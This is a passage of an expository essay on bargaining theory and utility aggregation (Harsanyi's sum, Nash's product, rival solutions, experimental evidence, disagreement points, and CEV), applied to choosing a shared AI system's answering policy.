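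Gonczarowski and Segev measure each person's range of utilities only over the Pareto frontier. They want a number for how far any option falls short of the best one, and they prove that six axioms determine this number up to the choice of unit. Their rule averages people's rescaled utilities and measures the shortfall from the highest average. In the running example, X has the highest average, 2/3, and Y averages 0.6, so Y falls short by about 0.07. W isn't on the frontier, so adding it doesn't change these numbers.

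This is the value of *k* that each method implies, in the units of the original table:

| Scaling method | *k* without W | *k* with W | Winner with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best option | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Utilities add up to 1 | 1 | 2.2 | Y |
| Equal variance | 1 | 2.1 | Y |
| Range over the Pareto frontier | 1 | 1 | X |

The last method looks much better than the others here, but it protects the result only against options that are worse for everyone than some other available option. Suppose Cal's utility for W is 1.01, slightly higher than his utility for Z, while Ann's and Ben's utilities for W are still −1. W is now on the frontier because it is Cal's favourite. It lengthens Ann's and Ben's ranges as before, and Y beats X by about 2.19 to 2. Cal can therefore change the result by proposing an option that he would love and the others would hate.

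The six axioms also depend on a choice of reference point. One of them requires that removing options not change the gaps between the remaining ones, as long as each person's best option and worst option on the frontier stay the same. Gonczarowski and Segev point out that if "worst option on the frontier" is replaced with "worst option", much the same argument leads to relative utilitarianism. Two nearly identical lists of axioms therefore lead to X and Y respectively once W is available.

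People can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. On the original menu, Cal could claim to like Y as much as Z. Under relative utilitarianism, Y would then score 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2 and beat X. Under variance normalization, moving an option to the end of the scale increases the spread of Cal's reported utilities and so reduces his weight, but Y would still win by about 2.07 to 2.

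### Evidence for comparing people's gains

Even if an AI system knew every choice that Ann and Cal would ever make for themselves, including choices among lotteries, it could not work out *k* without another kind of evidence.

Money is the usual candidate for a common unit of utility. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), one person would pay $100 for an item and another would pay $50, and it seems reasonable to give it to the first. A rule that ignores the units of people's utilities can't use this difference, because it would have to treat the case as if both had offered $50. But richer people can offer more, so adding up dollars gives their preferences more weight.

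Peitler and Schlag show that the way we measure surplus can change which prices look better. A firm can charge students $20 and adults $35 for the same product, or charge everyone $30. The single price lowers the students' *consumer surplus* (what they were willing to pay minus what they paid) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. The total rises by $11,250, so the single price looks better. If we measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would be if the product were free, the students' share falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the average share falls, so separate prices look better.

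Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, suggest looking at the median gain in money alongside the average, partly because the median doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. They also prove that ranking options by the median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Suppose that moving from Y to X is worth $30 to Ann and $20 to Ben, and that Cal would need $200 in compensation. The average is a loss of $50 and the median is a gain of $20. The median would be the same if Cal needed $200,000. In a group of three where nobody is indifferent, the median is positive exactly when two people gain, so for two options it gives the same answer as majority rule and, like majority rule, doesn't reflect how much Cal loses.

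Facts about people's lives are often better evidence than what they would pay. If a system knew frank answers would bring strangers to Cal's door, it could give him more weight. But it would still be relying on a judgement that safety at home matters more than frank answers, which doesn't follow from the facts alone.

Harsanyi proposed making such judgements impartial by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of turning out to be each person in the group. This removes self-interest, but to choose between X and Y, the observer still has to decide how bad it would be to live as Cal under X compared with living as Ann under Y. Two impartial observers can disagree about that. In an imaginary dialogue that Greaves quotes, Sen has a character explain where his welfare numbers come from: "They reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps".

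If an AI system makes the comparison, the views behind it are those of whoever trained the system, or of the people whose judgements it learned from. Those views could at least be made public. We can ask an AI system Börgers and Choo's question about probabilities, just as we can ask a planner, and if the answers are consistent, they reveal a value of *k* that Cal can inspect and object to. That would be better than a weight that nobody knows they have chosen.

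The comparison often doesn't need to be exact. If everyone affected agrees that Cal has between 1.5 and 2 times as much at stake as Ann or Ben, they can leave the figure open, because Y wins throughout that range. But if their estimates run from 1 to 2, X wins under some estimates and Y under others. They then have to settle on a value of *k* or use a rule that doesn't need one, such as Nash's, which multiplies people's gains.

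## Nash's bargaining solution, its axioms and its rivals

Nash's rule needs no exchange rate between Cal's utility and Ann's, because it multiplies people's gains over the disagreement point instead of adding them. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had in mind two people who can benefit from working together in more than one way, such as an employer and a union. (The Nash equilibrium is a different idea by the same mathematician. It is the one behind Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models.)

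A *bargaining problem* consists of a set of attainable utilities and a disagreement point. The set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because people can agree to a lottery between two options. Nash also assumed that at least one agreement would leave everybody better off than disagreement.

Ann, Ben and Cal can agree on policy X (answer freely), Y (answer within limits), Z (decline to answer) or a lottery over these. Suppose that without an agreement there will be no AI system, and that each finds this exactly as bad as their least favourite policy. The disagreement point is then (0, 0, 0). X and Z each leave someone with no gain, so their Nash products are 0. Y's is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

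A lottery between X and Y can give a slightly larger product. If it gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise, Ann and Ben each get 0.6 + 0.4*p* and Cal gets 0.6(1 − *p*), so the product is (0.6 + 0.4*p*)² × 0.6(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 1/6, where the utilities are (2/3, 2/3, 1/2) and the product is about 0.222. Doubling Cal's utilities would double every product, so the same lottery would still have the largest one.

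Now suppose that Ann and Ben could turn to a rival system worth 0.4 to each of them, while Cal would still get 0. Only gains above (0.4, 0.4, 0) count, so the product becomes (0.2 + 0.4*p*)² × 0.6(1 − *p*). It is largest at *p* = 1/2, which gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.3). Nobody's preferences among the three policies have changed, but Cal gets 0.2 less because Ann and Ben need the agreement less.

Nash gave an example in which two people, Bill and Jack, have nine things between them and no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball, even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because if he kept it he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. Comparing the 2 with the 1 is meaningless because Bill's units have no connection with Jack's.

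### Four axioms and a proof

Nash's theorem uses four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: people don't settle on an option if another would give all of them more.
- *Symmetry*: if the bargaining problem looks the same when two people trade places, they get equal utilities.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility doesn't change which option people choose.
- *Contraction independence*: if people would choose some option from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

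Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended contraction independence by arguing that if two rational people would settle on a certain bargain when every bargain was available, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the others. Such a promise shrinks the set of bargains without affecting their choice. The lecture notes *Bargaining* argue more simply that removing the alternatives to an option only makes that option easier to justify.

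Choosing the outcome with the largest Nash product satisfies all four axioms. For example, rescaling a person's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change which product is largest. To see why no other rule satisfies all four, suppose only Ann and Cal are bargaining, disagreement gives them (0, 0), and they can reach (1, 0.6), (0, 1) or any lottery over these three points. The largest product is at (1, 0.6).

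First, divide Cal's utilities by 0.6, so that this point becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, the rule must still choose the same option.

After this rescaling, no attainable pair of utilities adds up to more than 2. Suppose one did, at (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) with *a* + *b* above 0. A lottery that gives this point with a small probability *ε*, and (1, 1) otherwise, has a product of

(1 + *εa*)(1 + *εb*) = 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b*) + *ε*²*ab*.

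When *ε* is small enough, the last term is too small to matter and the product is above 1. But (1, 1) has the largest product, so no such point exists.

All the attainable points therefore fit inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). (If some options leave a person worse off than disagreement, a larger symmetric triangle works, with one side on the same line.) If Ann and Cal could reach every point in the triangle, symmetry would require equal utilities, and efficiency would require the highest equal utilities, (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also attainable in the smaller, actual set, contraction independence requires the rule to choose it there too. Undoing the rescaling gives (1, 0.6).

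The triangle is a hypothetical problem that is easy to solve because it is symmetric. By contraction independence, its solution is also the solution to Ann and Cal's actual problem, which is asymmetric.

### Best hopes and equal gains

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, show how that step can go wrong. Two members of a gourmet club get a discount if they order the same dish. One likes steak best, then roast beef, then shrimp, and the other has the opposite ranking. If the restaurant has only steak and roast beef, they might well settle on steak. Once shrimp is available, roast beef becomes the obvious compromise, even though neither ends up eating shrimp.

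A second objection is that Nash's rule can make someone worse off when the available options improve. Suppose Ann and Cal can get (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) or a lottery over these, with disagreement at (0, 0). By symmetry they choose (0.7, 0.7). Then a new option worth (1, 0.6) becomes available. Each person's maximum utility is still 1, and for any utility Ann gets, the most Cal can get is at least as high as before. Yet Nash's rule now selects (1, 0.6), so Cal's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

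*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces contraction independence with *monotonicity*, which says that Cal must not lose from such an improvement. For two people, exactly one rule satisfies monotonicity and Nash's remaining axioms. It gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain without leaving anyone else below the disagreement point. In this example, Ann's and Cal's utilities both rise from 0.7 to about 0.71.

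When disagreement gives Ann, Ben and Cal nothing, the rule chooses Y, because the most each could get is 1 and Y gives each of them 0.6. If Z is removed from the list, the most Cal could get falls to 0.6. The rule then gives X a probability of 2/7, and Cal's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Ann therefore has a reason to get Z removed, even though nobody was going to choose it. Under Nash's rule, she would gain nothing by removing it.

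Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules that give up scale invariance instead. The simplest, the *egalitarian solution*, gives everybody the same gain and makes it as large as possible. It satisfies both contraction independence and monotonicity, and it chooses Y when disagreement gives everyone 0. But if we double Cal's utilities, his gain looks twice as large as the others', so the solution shifts towards X until he has only 0.375 on his old scale. Anyone who uses this rule must first decide what counts as an equal gain, which again means choosing an exchange rate.

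If Ann and Ben have their rival system, Cal gets 0.30 under Nash's rule, 0.36 under the egalitarian solution and 0.40 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

*An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* shows that with three or more people, giving everyone the same fraction can be wasteful. Suppose one option gives Ann and Cal 1 each and Ben nothing, while another gives Ben and Cal 1 each and Ann nothing. Cal always gains as much as Ann and Ben put together, so all three can gain equally only if they all gain nothing. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) characterizes a version that avoids this waste by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest. In this example, the result is a coin flip between the two options.

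The three rules also differ in how they treat cautious people. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers two people sharing a pie. One person's utility equals their share. The other is averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of their share. Nash's rule gives the cautious person a third of the pie, and the other two rules give them about 38 per cent. The paper points out that anyone who trains a system to serve several agents faces the same decision between rules, and calls it "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

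Some critics of contraction independence doubt that there should be a single answer. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) argues that people often can't reduce efficiency and equity to one quantity, and weakens the axiom to allow rules that return a wider set of acceptable outcomes.

### Other routes to the product

Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives Nash's rule without contraction independence. It considers an arbitrator who thinks people's gains can be compared but doesn't know the exchange rate. This arbitrator would call a result unfair if some other option would give both people more than they would get by swapping their gains. Suppose Ann gains 0.5 and Cal 0.4, when they could have had 0.8 and 0.3. If a unit for Cal is worth 1.9 units for Ann, then on Ann's scale their gains are 0.5 and 0.76, and they could have had 0.8 and 0.57. Swapping their gains would give Ann 0.76 and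 Cal 0.5, and the other option gives both of them more than that.

Mariotti proves that Nash's rule is the only scale-invariant rule that never exposes the arbitrator to this complaint at any exchange rate. Swapping two gains doesn't change their product, so an option that beats the swapped pair must have a larger product. If a rule ever chooses an option without the largest product, the complaint is valid at some exchange rate, as it was for Ann and Cal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't always avoid the complaint.

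This result bears on what the rule is for. Mariotti quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who thinks it is a misunderstanding to treat Nash's axioms as criteria for a fair arbitrator. Mariotti agrees about the axioms but thinks the rule itself can be defended as fair. This defence is good for an arbitrator who knows nothing about the exchange rate, but much weaker for one who knows that strangers will come to Cal's door, because using the rule would mean ignoring that information.

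Efficiency need not be assumed either. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) replaces it with the requirement that everyone gain something. Suppose two people could get a utility of 1/2 each, but a rule gives them 1/4 each and wastes the rest. If we halve both utility scales, scale invariance requires the rule to give them 1/8 each. But the halved set lies inside the original one and still contains (1/4, 1/4), so contraction independence requires the rule to give them 1/4 each. A rule can avoid such contradictions only by wasting nothing or by giving people nothing, and the requirement that everyone gain rules out the second option. The result holds for any number of people.

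The *Nash programme* looks for bargaining procedures that lead to the same results as the axioms. In one of these, two people take turns making proposals, and each time someone rejects a proposal there is a small probability *q* that the talks collapse and both get 0. Let the first person propose (*a*₁, *a*₂) and the second propose (*b*₁, *b*₂). Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so *a*₂ = (1 − *q*)*b*₂ and *b*₁ = (1 − *q*)*a*₁. It follows that

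*a*₁*a*₂ = (1 − *q*)*a*₁*b*₂ = *b*₁*b*₂.

The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product, and the agreement with the largest product lies between them. As *q* shrinks, both proposals converge on that agreement. If the bargainers are dividing a dollar and care only about the money, whoever goes first gets about 53 cents when *q* is 0.1 and just over 50 cents when *q* is 0.01.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed this procedure and another in which people settle because they are impatient. Both lead to Nash's solution in the limit if we choose the right disagreement point for each, which is whatever would follow a collapse when people fear one, and endless delay when they are merely impatient.

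In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) objects that describing a problem by its utilities, as all of these arguments do, makes the axioms hard to judge. He gives five problems that look identical when written as utilities. In one, two people can share up to $4. In another, one of them could get as much as $16 and the other at most $4. In a third, they are dividing four apples and four bananas. Nash's symmetry axiom applies to all five, although only the problem of sharing $4 looks symmetric to someone who can see the goods. De Clippel recovers Nash's theorem for actual goods, but he has to add an axiom that people's preferences about unavailable outcomes do not affect the solution.

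### How people bargain in experiments

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 30 pairs of students, ten in each of three conditions. In the first condition, each pair could keep a dollar if they agreed how to divide it, and all ten pairs split it equally. In the second, one person could receive at most 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts 37.5 cents for that person and 62.5 for the other, but all ten pairs again split the dollar equally, as contraction independence requires.

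The third condition tested scale invariance. Each pair of students divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to one student and one cent to the other. Scale invariance predicts 30 chips each, which would pay 60 cents and 30 cents. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the student who got two cents per chip and 40 to the other, so both earned 40 cents.

A defender of Nash could reply that cents aren't utilities. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) addressed this by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each person could win only their own prize, and their share of the tickets was their probability of winning it. If a person's utility is 0 for losing and 1 for winning, their share of the tickets is their expected utility, whatever their attitude to risk. The size of the prizes therefore shouldn't matter, and Nash's rule predicts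 an equal split of the tickets.

When both people knew that one prize was $1.25 and the other $3.75, the person with the smaller prize got about 67 per cent of the tickets on average. When each person knew only their own prize, the split was almost equal.

That result left open the possibility that scale invariance holds when people can't see each other's payoffs. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) tested this with 184 games in which people divided chips. In some games, one person could get at most 150 chips and the other at most 75, and neither knew what the other's chips were worth. Scale invariance predicts 75 chips for the first person and 37.5 for the second, but most pairs took 50 each. People seem to equalize whatever they can see, which is money if they know the payoffs and chips if they don't.

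People usually don't waste things for the sake of equality, though. In one game, one person could have up to 60 per cent of the tickets and the other up to 30 per cent, and neither's share reduced the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 took the full 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a larger study, with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. About 86 per cent of pairs reached an agreement, and 99 per cent of the agreements divided all the hens. The results supported symmetry, contraction independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same.

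The study also found that people respond weakly to the disagreement point. Each person knew how many hens they would keep if the talks failed. Under Nash's rule, one more hen to fall back on should raise a person's share of the agreement by half a hen. In most treatments it raised their share by about a tenth of a hen. In one treatment, a person who could have earned 180 units without a deal most often accepted 100, because that was an equal split. More than half of the agreements there left someone with less than they would have had without a deal.

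The sums were small (180 units was €1.80 or ¥180), and people may bargain harder over a salary. Efficient agreements may also be easier to reach with hens than in ordinary life. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports that agreements in records of human negotiations fall well short of the best available, so a model trained to imitate those records would learn to accept worse agreements than it could get.

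People compare their gains when they can, and they often refuse to let a person with a better fallback take more. The experiments therefore make it hard to defend Nash's rule to Cal as a prediction of what the three of them would have agreed on by themselves, though they can't show that scale invariance is unfair.

### The disagreement point for a shared AI system

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, and both sides can estimate what it would cost them. It is much less clear what would happen if the users of an AI system failed to agree on how it should behave.

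*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which uses the Nash product as a model of fair compromise, doesn't treat this as a significant problem, because assigning utilities to a disagreement point is much like assigning them to any other option. That is true once somebody has said which outcome counts as disagreement. But Nash's rule gives very different results for different answers:

| Without an agreement | Utilities of Ann, Ben and Cal | Nash's choice | Result |
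|---|---|---|---|
| No system, as bad for each as their worst policy | (0, 0, 0) | X 1/6, Y 5/6 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.50) |
| No system, which Cal minds less | (0, 0, 0.5) | Y 5/6, Z 1/6 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.67) |
| A rival system for Ann and Ben | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | X 1/2, Y 1/2 | (0.80, 0.80, 0.30) |
| One person, drawn at random, decides | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | X 0.35, Y 0.65 | (0.74, 0.74, 0.39) |
| The current system, which answers freely | (1, 1, 0) | X | (1, 1, 0) |

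Cal ends up with anything from 0 to 0.67, although his preferences among the policies are the same in every row.

"No system" is a realistic disagreement point for a group that could do without one, such as an office deciding whether to adopt a shared assistant, but not for a product with millions of users. If those users can't agree, the developer will release whatever it had planned, so the developer's preference becomes the disagreement point.

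The status quo has the advantage that everyone can observe it. But if the current system already gives Ann and Ben their favourite policy, X, no change can benefit them and they can veto any change. Cal would then have to accept X because the developer happened to build it first.

Rival systems are the closest match to an ordinary market, in which people who dislike a product can switch to another. But some people have much better alternatives than others. Cal may have no rival system because too few people are like him for anyone to profit from serving them. That fact is a reasonable basis for predicting the terms he will get, but a poor reason to think he deserves worse ones.

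Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, meet the same difficulty, though nobody in their setting is literally bargaining. They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and treats the theories as if they were negotiating over what to do. There is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates for the disagreement point, including the worst available result for each theory, a random choice of one theory to decide, and doing nothing. They look for one that makes the resulting advice satisfactory. A developer could do the same, but would then be judging the results by a standard of fairness that the bargaining theory didn't provide.

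### Threats and coalitions

If a better fallback brings a better deal, people also gain by making other people's fallbacks worse. Navarro and Veszteg describe a game that Nash published in 1953, in which each person starts by announcing what they will do if the talks fail. Suppose Ann and Ben can threaten to release a system that publishes Cal's home address, an outcome worth −9 to him and 0 to each of them. With (0, 0, −9) as the disagreement point, Nash's rule chooses X for certain. Cal gets 0, which counts as a gain of 9 over his fallback.

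An arbitrator who wants to be fair has to exclude such threats before applying the rule. To do that, the arbitrator needs a view about what Ann and Ben are entitled to do if they don't reach a deal, much as a group needed a view about rights before voting by majority rule.

(People who are in a weak position can make threats too. In the experiment with the hens, most of the agreements that left someone below their fallback began with the poorer person proposing equal earnings and refusing to take any less.)

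Nash's rule assumes that nothing happens unless everybody agrees, but with three people, two might make a deal without the third. If any two people can choose the policy, Ann and Ben can have X and get 1 each, so they have no reason to accept the lottery that gives them 2/3 each. Cal can't tempt either of them away, because X is already their favourite. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extended the egalitarian solution to problems in which groups can act on their own, and showed that, given some other weak axioms, only solutions of this egalitarian kind are monotonic. Like the original, these solutions require interpersonal comparisons.

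Even when everybody has to agree, the outcome depends on who counts as a separate party. Suppose Ann and Ben, who want the same thing, send one negotiator for both of them. The product now has two factors instead of three and is largest at Y, where Ann and Ben each get 0.6 instead of 0.67. Conversely, a group could gain by splitting into several delegations.

A weighted Nash product solves this problem by raising each party's gain to a power that reflects that party's importance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use each moral theory's probability as its weight, so splitting one theory into two copies that share its probability doesn't change the result. If the joint negotiator has twice Cal's weight, the result is again X with probability 1/6. Weighting by the number of people seems natural here, but in a negotiation between countries, someone would have to decide whether a country of a billion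 people should get a thousand times the weight of a country of a million.

### Choosing the reference point by axioms

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, starts from a case where the outcome of disagreement is unclear. Two roommates occupy the only available apartment in town and have to agree on rules about cleaning, cooking and guests. If they can't agree, they still have to live together, and nobody can say in advance how that will go. People who share an AI system may be in much the same position.

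Vartiainen responds by choosing two outcomes together, a solution and a reference point from which to measure gains. He adapts Nash's axioms to such pairs and proves that, for two people, only one rule satisfies them. The rule picks the pair with the largest product of the two people's gains, among all pairs of attainable outcomes in which the solution is better for both than the reference point. The proof applies Nash's geometric argument at both ends of the set of attainable outcomes, fitting a symmetric rectangle around the set instead of a triangle.

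For Ann and Cal, the rule picks Y as the solution and a coin flip between X and Z as the reference point. The coin flip gives each 0.5, so each gains 0.1 from choosing Y. This seems a sensible way to describe what a compromise achieves, and it doesn't require guessing what would happen if they disagreed.

But the reference point now depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds an option V that gives Ann 0 and Cal −1. Although nobody wants V, it becomes the reference point, and the solution moves from Y to a lottery with a 7/12 chance of X and a 5/12 chance of Y. Ann's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.83, and Cal's falls from 0.6 to 0.25. Ann can therefore gain by adding V to the list, without having to threaten Cal with it.

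## The conflict between Harsanyi's sum and Nash's product

If Ann, Ben and Cal get no AI system unless they agree, Nash's rule selects a lottery between policy X (answer freely), with probability 1/6, and policy Y (answer within limits), with probability 5/6. A developer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises cannot strictly prefer that lottery to both X and Y.

If the developer has an expected-utility function W, the lottery is worth 1/6 × W(X) + 5/6 × W(Y). This is an average of W(X) and W(Y), so it can't be larger than both. But the Nash product ranks the lottery above both X and Y, because it is 0 for X, 0.216 for Y and about 0.222 for the lottery. Changing the weights in Harsanyi's sum can't produce this ranking, because it only changes W(X) and W(Y). At best, a weighted sum gives a tie. If Cal's utility counts 4/3 as much as Ann's or Ben's, X and Y both score 2, and so does every lottery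 between them.

Nash's rule conflicts with the premise that the group has an expected-utility function, because it violates an axiom behind that premise called *independence* (which is different from Arrow independence and contraction independence). The axiom requires that if a group prefers one option to another, it still does after each is mixed with the same chance of something else. The product ranks Y above X. Mixing Y with a 5/6 chance of Y just gives Y, and mixing X with a 5/6 chance of Y gives Nash's lottery. Independence therefore requires the group to prefer Y to the lottery, but the product ranks the lottery higher.

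### A coin flip that both people want

Suppose Ann and Cal are choosing between two options. Option S gives each of them a utility of 0.4 for certain. Option L flips a coin and gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. Each expects 0.5 from L, so both prefer it. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), we can apply Nash's product by multiplying the utilities in each possible result and then averaging the products, or by working out each person's expected utility and then multiplying.

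| Rule | Score of S | Score of L | Choice | Harsanyi premise it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add utilities | 0.8 | 1 | L | None |
| Multiply after the flip | 0.16 | 0 | S | Pareto condition |
| Multiply expected utilities | 0.16 | 0.25 | L | Expected utility for the group |

Multiplying utilities after the flip is an expected-utility rule, because it gives each result a value and averages those values. By Harsanyi's theorem it must sometimes violate the Pareto condition, and here it chooses S although both people prefer L. Multiplying expected utilities selects L, but the ranking reverses once the coin has landed. If Ann wins, the product is 0 for keeping that result and 0.16 for S, so the group now prefers to switch to S. The same happens if Cal wins. A group that always acts on its current ranking therefore ends up with S however the coin lands. With equal weights, the sum for L is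 1 both before and after the flip, so a group that adds has no reason to switch.

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) bases a uniqueness theorem on this kind of stability. Its *linearity* condition requires, roughly, that a group get the same expected result whether it decides before or after learning which situation it is in. Any efficient rule that satisfies linearity maximizes a weighted sum.

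Nash's rule violates linearity. Suppose a fair coin will be flipped tomorrow. If it lands heads, the only option gives Ann 1 and Cal 0. If it lands tails, they can divide one unit of utility however they like. If they wait for the result, Nash's rule divides the unit equally after tails, so Ann expects 0.75 and Cal expects 0.25. If they agree today, the rule gives Cal the whole unit after tails, because this maximizes the product of their expected utilities, and each expects 0.5. Cal therefore has a reason to push for an early agreement, while Ann has a reason to delay.

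Myerson also considered a weaker condition, which allows timing to matter as long as nobody loses by deciding early. Only weighted sums and egalitarian rules satisfy it together with efficiency and contraction independence. Nash's rule is neither, so under it someone sometimes loses by deciding early, as Ann does here.

The timing of decisions matters outside bargaining theory too. Prettenthaler points out that governments have to allocate money for victims both before and after an earthquake, which makes "help the worst off" ambiguous. Beforehand, it could mean helping the people with the worst prospects or preparing to help whoever turns out to suffer most.

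### An argument for building an AI that adds

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be. If people's extrapolated wishes still conflict, the AI needs a way to combine them. One argument, based on Harsanyi's theorem, is that the AI must add people's utilities.

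The argument assumes that each person and the AI have expected-utility functions, that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options where everyone prefers the same one. It follows that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Anyone who wants a different expected-utility function for the AI, perhaps one with a bonus for equality, has to accept that it could choose an option that is worse for everyone than an alternative.

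Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to D, but the AI prefers B to A because B is more equal. We offer the AI two lotteries. One gives A with a small chance of C instead, and the other gives B with the same small chance of D instead. Everyone prefers the first lottery. But if the chance is small enough, the AI's preference for B outweighs the difference between C and D, and it chooses the second. An AI that cares about something no person cares about will sometimes choose an option everyone likes less in order to get it.

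This is a good argument against adding a bonus for equality to an AI that maximizes expected utility, but it doesn't rule out every alternative to the sum. An AI that multiplies people's expected utilities never chooses an option if another would give everyone more, because the other option would have a larger product. The argument doesn't apply to this AI because it has no expected-utility function, so the question is whether an AI acting for many people needs one.

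The argument also shows only that a choice bad for everyone is possible, not how often such choices would happen or how much people would lose. Nascimento's approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem suggests that a small bonus for equality would do only limited damage.

Harsanyi's theorem is also limited by its assumption that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato think its failure to extend well to people with different beliefs challenges its use "for any purpose, and not only to defend utilitarianism". CEV might reduce this problem, since people who knew more would presumably disagree less about facts.

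The theorem also takes the list of people and their preferences as given. An AI that added up the utilities of whoever existed would have a reason to create people who are easy to satisfy, or to change the preferences of those who aren't. Adding up the utilities of a fixed group avoids this, but then somebody has to choose the group.

Finally, an AI that maximizes the sum can leave someone worse off than if nobody had built it. With equal weights it chooses X, which gives Cal 0. If Cal would have had 0.5 without any system, he has no reason to agree to this one. This seems a serious objection if the AI is supposed to be based on voluntary agreement. The objection is weaker if what Cal would lose was never rightfully his. A kidnapper would be worse off under an AI that freed his victim, but few people would think the AI should compensate him.

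### Garrabrant's case for the product

In 2022 Scott Garrabrant defended the product in a series of essays on what he called *geometric rationality*. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* reconstructs the proposal. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who might turn out to be anyone, takes the ordinary average of people's expected utilities. Garrabrant's observer takes the geometric mean, which for *n* people is the *n*th root of the product. The option with the largest geometric mean also has the largest product, so when everyone has equal weight, this is Nash's rule.

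Nash's rule is attractive partly because it protects against people who state enormous utilities. If Cal multiplies all his numbers by a thousand, a rule that adds them up as stated switches to Z (decline to answer). Nash's rule is scale invariant, so its choice stays the same. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would also protect the sum, but then options that nobody wants could affect the result.

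But Cal can still exaggerate how little he needs an agreement. If he claims that having no system would be worth 0.5 to him instead of 0, Nash's rule raises his utility from 0.5 to 0.67. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats the choice of zero as a major unsolved problem. Nash's rule must also exclude options that leave people below zero, because losses of 2 and 3 multiply to 6, just as gains of 2 and 3 do.

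Garrabrant also argues that the product gives people fair shares. Suppose Ann and Cal have $100 to divide, and each person's utility rises in proportion to their money. A weighted sum either gives everything to one of them or ranks all divisions equally. The product gives each of them $50. If Ann's gain has an exponent of 2 in the product and Cal's has an exponent of 1, Ann gets two thirds of the money. The same contrast arises if they allocate one indivisible prize by lottery.

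A defender of the sum can reply that this example depends on an unusual assumption. For most people, an extra dollar matters less the more they already have, so maximizing the sum of utilities also favours sharing. If each person's utility is the square root of their money, an equal division has the largest total. The disagreement is about cases where utility itself, which already accounts for this effect, can be transferred one for one.

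There is also an exchange rate at which the sum and equality both support Nash's lottery, which gives Ann and Ben 2/3 each and Cal 1/2. If a unit for Cal counts as 4/3 units for Ann or Ben, all three gain the same amount, and no other lottery has a larger total. Like Mariotti's argument, this helps only an arbitrator who knows nothing about the true exchange rate, because the 4/3 is derived from the available options.

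*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how expensive it can be to ignore the exchange rate. Imagine that two people are dividing 100 tokens, which Alice can sell for a cent each and Bob can sell for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, Nash's rule gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, the rule gives him all the tokens and splits the billion dollars equally. Bob still gets $500 million, but Alice now gets $500 million instead of 50 cents. The improvement comes from using money to compare what the tokens are worth to them. (One reader objected that Alice's half is too generous, since it ignores how little she could have made from the tokens herself.)

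### Weighted products and efficient outcomes

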